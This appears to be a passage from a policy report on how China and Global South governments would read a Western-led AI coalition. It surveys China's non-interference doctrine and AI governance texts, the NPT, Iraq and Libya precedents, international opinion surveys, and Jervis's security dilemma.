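By 2021 the doctrine also placed duties on other governments. *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, compiled by CCDCOE, the Estonian centre behind the Tallinn Manual, quotes two of them. The first forbids states to support or allow separatists' use of digital technology to undermine another state's territorial integrity, security or social stability. The second forbids them to knowingly let their territory be used for online activities that undermine "national security or interests". The duty in the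 Corfu Channel case concerned acts that violate another state's rights. "Interests" is a much broader term than "rights", and Beijing could use it against a country that merely hosts a Tibetan exile website.

Xi announced the Global Security Initiative in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It extended the doctrine of non-interference from a state's internal affairs to its surroundings. In *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls sovereign equality and non-interference the most fundamental norms of international relations. It also says that no country should gain security at another's expense, and that everyone should take the "legitimate security concerns" of all countries seriously. A government can use these principles to object to an alliance next door even if the alliance does not interfere in its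 domestic politics. China can use them to object to American alliances in its region, from Japan to the Philippines.

The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2023) found that the paper mostly restated old principles and existing activities under a new label. PRIF thought the label still mattered because it signalled that China wanted a much larger role in world politics. Wang (2024), in *Chinese diplomacy upholds peaceful coexistence*, also stresses the continuity with the Five Principles but treats it as a strength. Neither explains what makes a security concern "legitimate", or who decides. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, recalled that when Xi first announced the initiative, even Chinese diplomats had only a vague idea of what was in it.

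### What the AI texts rule out

China's foreign ministry issued the country's main statement on AI, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a year after the United States restricted chip sales to China. In July 2025 a conference in Shanghai published the more practical *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Two months later Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that China advocated five principles for AI governance: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real actions (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). He did not list non-interference by name, but he called for upholding the UN Charter. In July 2026 the ministry published *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026).

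| Subject | 2023 initiative | 2025 action plan | Ma, September 2025 | 2026 position paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to develop AI | Equal for all countries, whatever their social system | Support for countries to develop AI in line with national conditions | A right of all countries, whatever their size or wealth | Free choice of AI path, technologies, products and services |
| Exclusive groups | No groups that obstruct other countries' AI | No clause | AI governance is not for wealthy nations alone | No "small-circle governance"; no forced choice of sides |
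| Chips and supply chains | No technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures | Fewer technology barriers | No overstretched idea of national security | Open supply chains; no technological monopolies |
| Interference | No use of AI to intervene in internal affairs, social systems or social order | Respect for national sovereignty | AI must not become an instrument of hegemony | Non-interference in cyberspace; no sabotage of critical infrastructure |

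The equal right to develop AI rules out denying countries chips. It also rules out making AI benefits depend on a country's politics, because the 2023 wording covers countries regardless of their "social system". Amodei's offer to share benefits with states that help promote democracy sets such a condition. Read literally, the equal right would also forbid an agreement that lets only a few trusted countries train the most powerful models, even if the reason was safety.

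The 2023 clause on exclusive groups condemns only those formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI", so a few governments could test dangerous models together and share defences without breaching it. Zelikow and colleagues' inner circle could probably comply, provided it did not also run the export controls. The 2026 paper goes further. It opposes replacing international governance with rules made in a small circle, and it denies any country the right to impose rules on others unilaterally. Under these principles, the coalition could still align its members' safety rules, but it could not expect outside states to follow them. The paper also objects to private companies taking over the role of governments, which could count against a coalition proposed by the heads of American AI companies.

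The ban on using AI to intervene in internal affairs targets conduct that Amodei openly recommends. An "information war" against autocracies, or an AI adviser for dissidents, would break it even if all the AI's output was true, because the clause also protects "social order". The 2023 initiative also calls on AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries where they sell. An American chatbot in an authoritarian state would then have to follow local censorship rules.

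China's idea of non-interference would also rule out covert sabotage. The 2026 paper includes "defense science, technology and industry" in the infrastructure that no country may attack, which would probably cover a rival's military AI programme. Cyber sovereignty would require a coalition team to get the host state's consent before entering foreign servers to stop an escaped AI agent. None of the four AI texts makes an exception for emergencies.

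Military superiority conflicts with the Global Security Initiative's rule against gaining security at others' expense. China also objects on theoretical grounds. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), from China's State Council Information Office, blames disunity and injustice partly on two Western theories: hegemonic stability theory, which holds that one dominant power keeps order, and democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies rarely fight each other. Amodei's "eternal 1991" depends on something close to both. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) notes that the Chinese paper appeared just as the G7 issued its own proposals for world affairs.

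The 2025 action plan has no clause against exclusive groups. It covers shared laboratories, emergency responses to AI threats and platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments. China proposed WAICO in the same month as the plan, and had good reason to sound inviting while recruiting members.

The 2026 paper's main addition is digital sovereignty. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026), a spokesman presented it as the next important principle after cyber sovereignty, which concerned a government's right to regulate its own internet. Digital sovereignty adds a right to buy AI from whomever it likes. This suits Vietnam and other states that hedge, as well as Chinese companies that want to sell them AI. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) observes that European governments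 use the same term mostly for control over their own data and infrastructure. They use it less for a right to be left alone.

### Does China follow its own rule?

China has repeatedly used trade to punish governments for decisions that were theirs to make. Its salmon imports from Norway collapsed after a committee in Oslo gave the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a jailed Chinese dissident. South Korea lost Chinese tour groups in 2017 after it agreed to host an American missile defence system. Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020 and soon faced heavy duties on its barley and wine. Lithuanian goods were held up at Chinese customs in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese".

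Chinese officials usually gave other reasons, such as food safety, dumping or public anger. A better legal defence is that the Nicaragua judgment treated even a full trade embargo as consistent with the customary rule of non-intervention, but that defence would protect American chip controls equally well. China's own doctrine is stricter than the law because it condemns "unilateral coercive measures" in general, and by this standard China has interfered many times.

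China's export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need, are an even closer parallel. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials condemn this kind of control as "long-arm jurisdiction" when it appears in American chip rules. Beijing called its own measure a lawful export control and suspended it within weeks as part of a trade truce with Washington.

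Ukraine is the gravest case. Russia's invasion plainly violated Ukraine's territorial integrity, yet China abstained when the UN General Assembly condemned it in March 2022. The State Council Information Office still calls the war the "Ukraine crisis". Its four principles for settling the war begin with the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all countries, but they also include the "legitimate security concerns of all parties". Critics can fairly argue that the reference to security concerns gives Russia an excuse. Under international law, Ukraine decides its own foreign policy, including whether to join a Western alliance.

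Chinese officials reply that they support peace talks and did not start the war. In 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, urged other countries to stop fuelling the conflict and blaming China, according to China Daily. He also rejected the slogan "today's Ukraine is tomorrow's Taiwan". His objection has some logic, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and Ukraine as a sovereign state. But recognising Ukraine as sovereign strengthens its claim to China's support. The security clause could also cause trouble over AI. If a neighbour of China joined a chip coalition, Beijing could defend the neighbour's right to choose its partners or complain that the choice threatened Chinese security, and it could cite its own texts for either position.

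Another criticism is that the doctrine protects rulers from their own people. Hao, a Chinese writer, acknowledged in the American military journal *PRISM* that critics of cyber sovereignty see a conflict with human rights and point to China's internet firewall. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes Chinese AI models that still reflect political restrictions and new technology that identifies tools for getting around censorship. The group worries that WAICO could spread such controls abroad. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, notes that China signed a UNESCO declaration in 2021 calling for an end to mass surveillance, a pledge that would have banned its own practices.

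Xi answered in Wuzhen that freedom needs order, and that governments should respect users' right to express themselves within the law. The State Council Information Office argues that security and development advance human rights, and says China has joined 29 human rights instruments. Both replies depend on Zhou's 1955 claim that the Chinese people chose their government. If they did, a foreigner who tries to change the system is overriding their decision. But the Party allows no national election in which the people could choose another government, so the claim remains untested. Rejecting the Party's claim to speak for the people does not establish that outsiders may step in, because foreign governments with AI might not speak for the people any better.

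Chinese practice has also become more flexible since the 2000s, largely because so many Chinese companies and workers went abroad. In 2006 and 2007 Beijing pressed Sudan, an important oil supplier, to admit UN peacekeepers to Darfur. In 2011 it voted for UN sanctions on Libya's government and evacuated more than 30,000 Chinese citizens from the country. In a 2014 study for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, Duchâtel, Bräuner and Zhou described a slow shift away from non-interference. Wang Yizhou, a scholar at Peking University, had already proposed "creative involvement", a more active diplomacy that would avoid Western-style intervention.

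By 2026 China had sent more than 50,000 peacekeepers abroad, according to the State Council Information Office. The office also takes credit for a ceasefire in northern Myanmar and describes joint operations with Thailand, Myanmar and Laos against online scam centres. Chinese officials can reconcile much of this with non-interference because the host government consented or the Security Council authorised it. In practice, consent often decides whether Beijing regards an action as interference. China might therefore accept a joint operation against a rogue AI agent but denounce the same action if the coalition took it alone.

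China's record, which includes blocking barley imports from another country, weakens its claim to be a neutral guardian of sovereignty, but it does not make the objections wrong. Brazil or Kenya could raise the same objections to an exclusive AI club without having that record.

### What China might trade

Governments don't announce which principles they would compromise on, so any list of them is partly guesswork. Huang makes a useful start by separating three concerns in the 2023 initiative: access to AI, sovereignty and security. Of these, access looks the most negotiable.

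China appears willing to accept a small group with unequal rules when it belongs to the group, and the best evidence is its position on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and is meant to keep all others from acquiring the weapons, so states do not have an equal right to develop the technology. Under its Global Security Initiative, China supports the treaty and offers to help other countries with export controls on weapons technology. If China had a real share in writing an AI coalition's rules, it might therefore drop most of its complaints about "exclusive groups", although it would still need to explain the deal to the developing countries it claims to represent.

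The terms of the seat would matter a great deal. Beijing could probably accept the safety institute and safeguards that Zelikow and colleagues ask for, but the Party would almost certainly refuse Amodei's condition on repression at home, because it regards control of information as part of its own security.

Offering China advanced chips would probably influence Beijing less than it once did. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) still counts export controls on these chips among the barriers that divide the world, along with rules that keep data inside a country, which China itself imposes. Xiao also argues that AI governance must not become a tool of containment. But when Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it because they had learned that a supplier can cut them off. An offer of chips might soften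 Beijing's complaints about supply chains for a while, but Chinese planners would keep building up a domestic supply.

The two sides want many of the same things on safety, so they have less to bargain over. The 2023 initiative calls for AI that stays under human control, testing according to risk, and systems that people can monitor and trace. Huang saw this as the most promising area for cooperation. Inspections or monitoring of computing power might be possible if China had agreed to them and they applied equally to American data centres.

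Beijing would probably keep objecting to dissidents using foreign AI, to uninvited operations in Chinese networks and to a lasting American military advantage, whatever it received in return. Each of these affects the Party's hold on power or China's ability to defend itself. Taiwan's status is a similar issue, and a particular problem for the coalition because any serious chip coalition needs the island's factories, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If the coalition also gave Taiwan's government a seat beside other states, Beijing would see this as interference in the oldest and most sensitive sense, and offering China membership would be very unlikely to change that.

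## Why do many Global South governments distrust Western-led security orders?

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America distrust Western-led security arrangements. The oldest reason is colonial rule, which was the common ground at the 1955 Bandung Conference. Officials also cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2011 intervention in Libya. In each case, other governments accepted that there was a danger, but the powerful states then decided for themselves what their own promises meant, and nobody could overrule them.

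### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes, nuclear-weapon states and all others. The UN disarmament office's copy of the text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by little more than two years. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only as a country without nuclear weapons.

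Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The ban on acquiring weapons is much easier to enforce than the disarmament clause, because inspectors can report a country that diverts uranium to a bomb, while the disarmament clause has no deadline and no inspectors. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also block any amendment.

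The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage. They gave it up in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, treated the extension as the turning point because it made five countries' arsenals permanently legitimate. Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, was defending the five nuclear tests India had just carried out. He asked why deterrence would work for the West but not for India, and said that nuclear protection stretched from Vancouver to Vladivostok while Africa and southern Asia had none. The Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* notes that Indian officials had used the word "apartheid" since the late 1960s, and that people can reject the charge of racism and still recognise its political force.

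Singh's history is selective. India had tested a device 21 years before the extension he blamed. He also directed much of his anger at China, which he accused of helping Pakistan build its bomb and of insisting on a clause that pressured India to sign the 1996 test ban. The club he objected to had two communist founders, so it was only partly Western-led.

Unlike India, most of the Global South joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa, which had itself lived under apartheid, dismantled its six bombs, joined in 1991 and helped to negotiate the treaty's extension in 1995. These members resent that the nuclear powers have not completed their half of the bargain, which was to work toward disarmament. The nuclear powers can fairly reply that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals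 has expired, and when 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, every nuclear-armed state stayed away.

The treaty's review conference in May 2026 added to the resentment. Although the five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled over one another's arsenals, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that they worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa, along with Ireland and New Zealand, complained that the nuclear states had shown too little flexibility.

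The conference was the third in a row to fail, and the immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Iran objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Many other states wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament.

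Zelikow and colleagues discuss a similar bargain for AI, with limits on AI activity in return for a share of the benefits. Governments that have waited since 1970 for nuclear disarmament will probably want the AI benefits early, or at least on a fixed schedule. They would also be giving up more. A country can renounce nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but an AI model that could help design a weapon may also be the one that writes software and assists doctors.

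### Iraq and the problem of secret evidence

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and sent weapons inspectors back. The American ambassador assured the other members that the resolution contained no hidden trigger for war. Three months later Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the Council satellite photographs and played intercepted conversations. He said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and that solid sources supported every statement he made.

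The inspectors were finding much less. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain wanted a second resolution but could not win over enough of the six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. A leaked memo showed that the United States had asked British intelligence to help eavesdrop on several of these delegations. The invasion went ahead without the resolution. An American-led search team then found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. The main source for the mobile laboratories later admitted that he had made them up.

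Governments in both the North and the South were split over the Iraq war. France and Germany opposed it, while the Philippines, Colombia and Uganda supported it. India's parliament deplored the invasion, and its government later refused an American request for troops. Still, the six undecided governments had good reason to conclude that they should not vote for a war based on intelligence they could not check. Whether American officials lied or were honestly mistaken matters morally, but the consequences for Iraqis were much the same.

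A coalition that accused a country of hiding a dangerous AI system would face a worse version of the same difficulty. The evidence might be secret tests, and a copied model fits on a few hard drives. But Iraq also showed that independent inspection can work. The inspectors, who had access to the sites and no stake in the decision to go to war, came closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies did.

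### Libya and the limits of a mandate

The intervention in Libya began with far more support. In 2005 all UN members had accepted the responsibility to protect, the principle that the Security Council may act when a state manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. The African Union's founding treaty had gone further, giving the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

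When Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebel-held Benghazi in March 2011, the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. The UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Nigeria, South Africa and Gabon voted in favour. Brazil, India, China, Russia and Germany abstained.

A month later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine Libya's future with him in power. NATO aircraft kept attacking his forces for months after Benghazi was safe. France dropped weapons to rebels despite an arms embargo, and an African Union peace plan failed. In October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy, and rebels captured and killed him. Within three years Libya was in another civil war.

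Evans (2012), a former Australian foreign minister and one of the doctrine's main architects, argued in *Mass Atrocities and the Use of Force* that the intervention saved thousands of people in Benghazi from a massacre. Defenders add that civilians would not have been safe while Gaddafi could still attack them, and the phrase "all necessary measures" is broad. But in 2016 a British parliamentary committee found that the British government had overstated the threat to civilians and had let a limited operation drift into regime change. Even if Evans is right about Benghazi, the states that voted to protect the city had not agreed to overthrow Gaddafi's government.

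Russia cited Libya when it and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011. India, Brazil and South Africa abstained. Gaddafi had given up a secret nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 North Korean officials called that deal a trick to disarm him. A government asked by an AI coalition to give up some capability in exchange for assurances would find this example hard to ignore.

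Brazil responded with a proposal for reform called "responsibility while protecting", which President Dilma Rousseff introduced at the UN in September 2011. Under the principles Brazil set out, prevention came first, force could be used only after peaceful means had failed, and military action needed the Security Council's authorisation and had to stay within limits of scope and time. In a concept note that November, Brazil also asked the Council to monitor how states carried out its mandates.

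Brazil had taken on intervention work itself before it made its 2011 proposal. *Brazil and the Responsibility to Protect* (Kenkel, 2015) describes the country's leading role in the UN operation in Haiti from 2004. SAIIA (2013), a South African research institute, found that Brazilian diplomats had replaced strict non-intervention with "non-indifference", a position roughly halfway to the responsibility to protect. Western governments showed little enthusiasm for the proposal, and Brazil soon stopped promoting it. The proposal's conditions would be easy to apply to an emergency operation against an escaped AI agent. Such an operation could have a written purpose, an end date and a duty to report afterwards.

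### Who has a say over AI?

The usual evidence of exclusion in AI is a count in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The count covers seven non-UN initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD (whose members are mostly rich economies) and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 took part in none of them, and only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all seven. The 118 include 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

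The top of this ranking means little, because only G7 members could endorse the G7 statement and so score seven out of seven. The count also leaves out UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to every UN member. The bottom of the ranking is more informative, because a state needed only one connection to avoid a zero, and most African governments had none. Many Global South governments accepted when organisers invited them. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley declaration.

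Participation has widened since the count. The General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that India and the African Union took an active part in that year's Paris summit, but it still finds that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice.

Even if the excluded states were given a seat, governments would still disagree about what AI rules are for. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, by former US Trade Representative Froman, contrasts the West's interest in existential risk with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's emphasis on access, climate resilience and inclusive growth at the summit India hosted in February 2026. For countries like India, Froman writes, the imminent danger is that a few rich nations will capture AI's benefits.

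African governments have set out their own list of AI risks in the African Union's AI strategy. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how the strategy sorts these into environmental, system-level and structural risks and risks to African values. They include electronic waste, data centres that threaten water supplies, biased systems, unemployment and the loss of local knowledge. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, so a government in such a country may reasonably fund internet cables before tests for rogue AI.

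But the contrast between Western safety and Southern development is easy to exaggerate. Okolo and Raji point out that a Nigerian AI bill has no provision on inclusive growth, while the OECD's principles include one. Poor countries would suffer badly from an engineered pandemic or a failure of global finance, and have less money to recover. Their complaint is mainly about priorities and who sets them, and a coalition could answer part of it by funding both safety and development work.

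Dependence on foreign AI is harder to fix. Froman puts about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, which leaves 10 per cent for everyone else. Okolo and Raji argue that imported systems, trained mostly on Western data, often suit local conditions poorly, and they call the result a form of technological colonialism. That term may be too strong for a product that people choose to use, but a hospital or tax office that runs on a foreign model can still lose access if another government decides to cut it off.

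Export controls make this fear more concrete. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that the controls make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. The China-hosted conference has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the argument relies more on plausible reasoning than on measurement.

### What the surveys show

Public opinion is less hostile to the United States than these histories might suggest. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, and separate samples in the United States, between January and June 2025. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

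A year later, Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries on their general views of the two powers for *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*. Eight Global South countries appear in both surveys. All figures are percentages of adults.

| Country | Trust US on AI, 2025 | Trust EU on AI, 2025 | Trust China on AI, 2025 | Favourable to US, 2026 | Favourable to China, 2026 |
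|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79 | 72 | 79 | 63 | 78 |
| India | 64 | 44 | 27 | 45 | 23 |
| Kenya | 62 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 76 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 58 | 64 | 29 | 72 |
| South Africa | 50 | 42 | 57 | 35 | 52 |
| Argentina | 35 | 31 | 39 | 44 | 50 |
| Brazil | 35 | 26 | 32 | 47 | 46 |
| Mexico | 24 | 35 | 38 | 40 | 59 |

In these eight countries the EU drops from first place to last, with a median of 43 per cent trusting it on AI, compared with 48 per cent for China and 52 per cent for the United States. Nigerians, Indians and Kenyans were far more likely to trust the United States on AI than the French (21 per cent) or Germans (33 per cent) were. The EU's highest ratings come mainly from Europeans and people in other rich countries.

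These answers probably reflect people's views of countries more than their views of AI. Only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard a lot about it, and people who liked a country in general tended to trust it on AI. The 2025 figures for the United States therefore look out of date, because Pew Research Center (2026), which ran both surveys, found that favourable views of the country had since fallen by at least ten points in Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa.

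The survey results on interference are much closer to what governments say. Schulman and colleagues found that a median of 75 per cent of people across 17 middle-income countries said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45 per cent for China. In South Africa, 64 per cent also thought China takes their country's interests into account, while 42 per cent thought the United States does.

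People can distrust a supplier and still use its products. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy. Respondents trusted AI models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three-quarters thought it important to keep their data in their own country. Most of those who distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

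### Where the generalisation breaks down

India has the best-known complaint about the nuclear order, but its public is among the friendliest to the United States on AI and among the most suspicious of China. India's disputed border with China explains much of this. India's government also wants to join the leading powers more than it wants to end their privileges. After the 1998 tests, Singh insisted that India was now a nuclear-weapon state whether or not others recognised it as one. In the survey, 89 per cent of Indians trust their own government to regulate AI, the highest share of any public.

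Only about a third of Brazilians trust the United States or China on AI, a quarter trust the EU, and only 36 per cent trust Brazil itself. By contrast, around 60 per cent of Kenyans trust each of the three outside powers. Kenya became a major non-NATO ally of the United States in 2024, and that year its police led a UN-authorised security mission in Haiti.

Governments and their publics can also disagree. Pakistan has been a major non-NATO ally since 2004, yet only 15 per cent of Pakistanis have a favourable view of the United States, against 90 per cent for China. Mexico's economy depends on American trade, but Mexicans trust Washington on AI less than any other public in the table does. A government could therefore join a coalition and then struggle to defend the agreement at home. No comparable survey covers officials, so claims about what "the Global South" thinks usually rest on speeches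 and UN votes.

Supporters of a coalition can fairly reply that many of these states ask for Western protection despite this history. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East and sent aircraft to the Libya campaign. After the Israeli strike on Doha in September 2025, it obtained an American promise to treat any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. The Philippines has a defence treaty with Washington and opened more bases to American forces in 2023. Schulman and colleagues found that 81 per cent of Filipinos consider the United States a reliable partner, while 42 per cent think the same of China.

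This shows that few of these governments object to Western power as such, and those with a dangerous neighbour often want more of it, though they may still distrust it. Saudi Arabia, another American partner, signed a defence pact with Pakistan in the same month as the Doha strike. ECFR's *How Trump is making China great again* reports that people feel their countries are freer than ever to choose their friends.

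A base agreement also differs from most of what an AI coalition would do, because the host government asks for the base, negotiates the terms and can end the arrangement. Chip controls would affect a country whether or not its government had asked for them. An offer to defend hospitals and power grids against AI attacks would be closer to the security these governments already seek. India spent much of the 1960s looking for an international guarantee against China's bomb, and Singh's complaint thirty years later was partly that nobody had given it one.

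## How would an outside state read each of the coalition's measures?

A government outside the coalition has to judge the intentions of the coalition's leaders from what they build, what they refuse to sell and whom they admit. Even a coalition with honest aims could frighten it. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard account of how this happens.

### The security dilemma

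A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts and cut off trade. When Germany built a large fleet, Britain objected that the ships could only be meant for use against it. Jervis thinks the British were right about the German fleet's purpose but often overlooked how easily their own fleet could seize German colonies and trade.

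Assurances do little when the same weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so even an outside state that fully trusted Amodei and every current G7 government would have to ask who will control the coalition's AI in ten years.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether other states can tell preparations for the two apart. If attack is easier and the preparations look alike, the world is "doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and are tempted to strike first. If defence is easier but the preparations still look alike, states with modest demands can usually all be safe enough. If attack is easier but the preparations look different, peaceful states at least get a warning. The world is safest when defence is easier and the preparations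 look different.

Advanced AI is probably closer to the dangerous end. A model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to break in, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether its chips are being used to design drugs or drones. Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attackers in the long run. Jervis also observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, so an outside state could mistake the secret defensive research that Zelikow and colleagues recommend for offensive work.

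Supporters of the coalition can cite the same article, in which Jervis notes that fear holds coalitions together better than hope of gain does. Most great campaigns of conquest were the work of one dominant nation, while groups of rough equals have usually defended the existing order. Thirty democracies that needed one another's consent would be unlikely to attempt conquest. But the members of an AI coalition would not be rough equals, since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. An outside state would want to know whether the other members could stop the United States from acting.

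The dilemma can also draw states into each other's domestic politics. Jervis cites a historian's summary of how Metternich, Austria's foreign minister after the Napoleonic Wars, justified supervising the Italian states. Metternich argued that every state is sovereign at home, but that a false step there may disturb its neighbours' peace and so amounts to interference in their affairs. The great powers therefore had a duty to supervise smaller governments. If "false step" meant training an unsafe AI model, a coalition could use almost the same argument today. Its argument would be stronger than Metternich's, because an escaped model or an engineered virus really would cross borders. But the coalition, like Austria, would decide for itself what counted as a false step.

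### The precedent of missile defence

Defending cities against missiles can threaten a rival state. Under nuclear deterrence, each side is safe because it could destroy the other's cities even after being attacked. A state that could protect its own cities might strike first and block the weakened retaliation. Jervis therefore classes city defences as offensive. Some American arms controllers opposed them for this reason but accepted defences around missile silos, which protect only the ability to retaliate.

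The Soviet Union did not always see it this way. In 1967, when it was building a missile shield around Moscow, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged Premier Alexei Kosygin to limit such systems. Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat from countries such as North Korea and Iran. It then installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Russia had well over a thousand warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, so 44 interceptors could not have stopped a Russian attack. Russia still objected, mainly because the system might grow. In 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater nuclear drone and a manoeuvring warhead as Russia's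 answer to the American withdrawal.

China had a much smaller arsenal, so it had more to fear from a modest shield. It also complained that the radar of the American missile defence system in South Korea could reach deep into Chinese territory. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly described Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a shield over the whole United States, as deeply destabilising.

Some of this was probably for show. Russia has kept its own shield around Moscow, and would have replaced many of its ageing missiles anyway. Two weeks after the joint statement, the Kremlin's spokesman called Golden Dome a sovereign matter for the United States. But new missiles are expensive, so Russia's weapons programmes are better evidence of fear than its speeches.

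Despite this fear, the leaders of all three countries agreed in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the text in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration contains nothing about missile defence or AI.

Outside states can also object to requests for openness. In August 2026 a group of 41 states led by the United States called for a day's notice of ballistic missile launches. China dismissed the request as political theatre, and Russia asked for a detailed explanation (RuNews24, *«Политический спектакль»*, 2026). Advance notice makes accidental war less likely, and the idea is decades old. China's answer suggests that states judge such a proposal partly by who drafts it, and an AI coalition would face the same problem with its safety rules.

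### Chip denial

The coalition's stated reason for denying chips is to keep powerful AI away from governments that would use it for repression or war. Amodei credits American controls with much of the country's lead in AI and wants allies to adopt similar ones. A coalition that wanted to dominate would impose the same controls, so an outside state can infer very little about motives from them. Chinese officials treat the controls as containment. Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who rejected "ideological lines" and technological blockades.

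China would probably object to any controls aimed at it. The reactions of friendlier states are more informative, and the United States tested them in January 2025 with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the diffusion rule). *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes the rule's three tiers: trusted allies would get chips with few formalities, countries of concern would get none, and everyone else would have a quota. The rule also covered exports of model weights.

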